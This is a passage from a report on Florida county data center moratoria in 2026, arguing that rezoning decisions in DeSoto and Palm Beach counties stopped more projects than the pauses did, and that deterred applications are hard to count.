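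The number is an even poorer measure of projects stopped, because many of the counties had no application to stop. Lakeland's is the clearest case of a pause halting a named project. Elsewhere, ordinary land-use decisions did more to stop projects. DeSoto's moratorium exempted the large project there, but *DeSoto County rejects data center rezoning, with another vote ahead* (Herman, 2026) reports that commissioners rejected a rezoning for it on October 27. They blocked it again the next night, according to *DeSoto data center proposal blocked again Wednesday night* (WGCU, 2026). In Martin County, a project filed before the second reading stayed under consideration.

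Palm Beach County rejected Project Tango two months before it adopted its pause. After a 12-hour hearing in July, commissioners voted 5-1 against a zoning change for a data center of 1 million square feet and more than 2 million square feet of warehouses, according to The Real Deal's *Palm Beach County nixes proposed Project Tango data center* (2026). But an earlier approval for more than 2 million square feet of data center and warehouse space remained valid, according to Hoffman's *Palm Beach County commissioners reject Project Tango* (2026).

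By late August, Florida had approved only one hyperscale data center, which faced two lawsuits and a recall, according to Axios' *Data center backlash spreads in Florida. Here's what to know* (2026). Smaller data centers were going up around Miami with much less attention. Residents near one of them, Iron Mountain, received little or no information because the county code classified it as a "telecommunications hub."

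A moratorium may also stop projects before anyone applies to build them, and these are almost impossible to count. In the business impact estimate for Palm Beach County's moratorium, staff estimated that two businesses a year would be unable to apply. The county has more than 100 times Alachua's population, so even one deterred developer would be a lot for Alachua.
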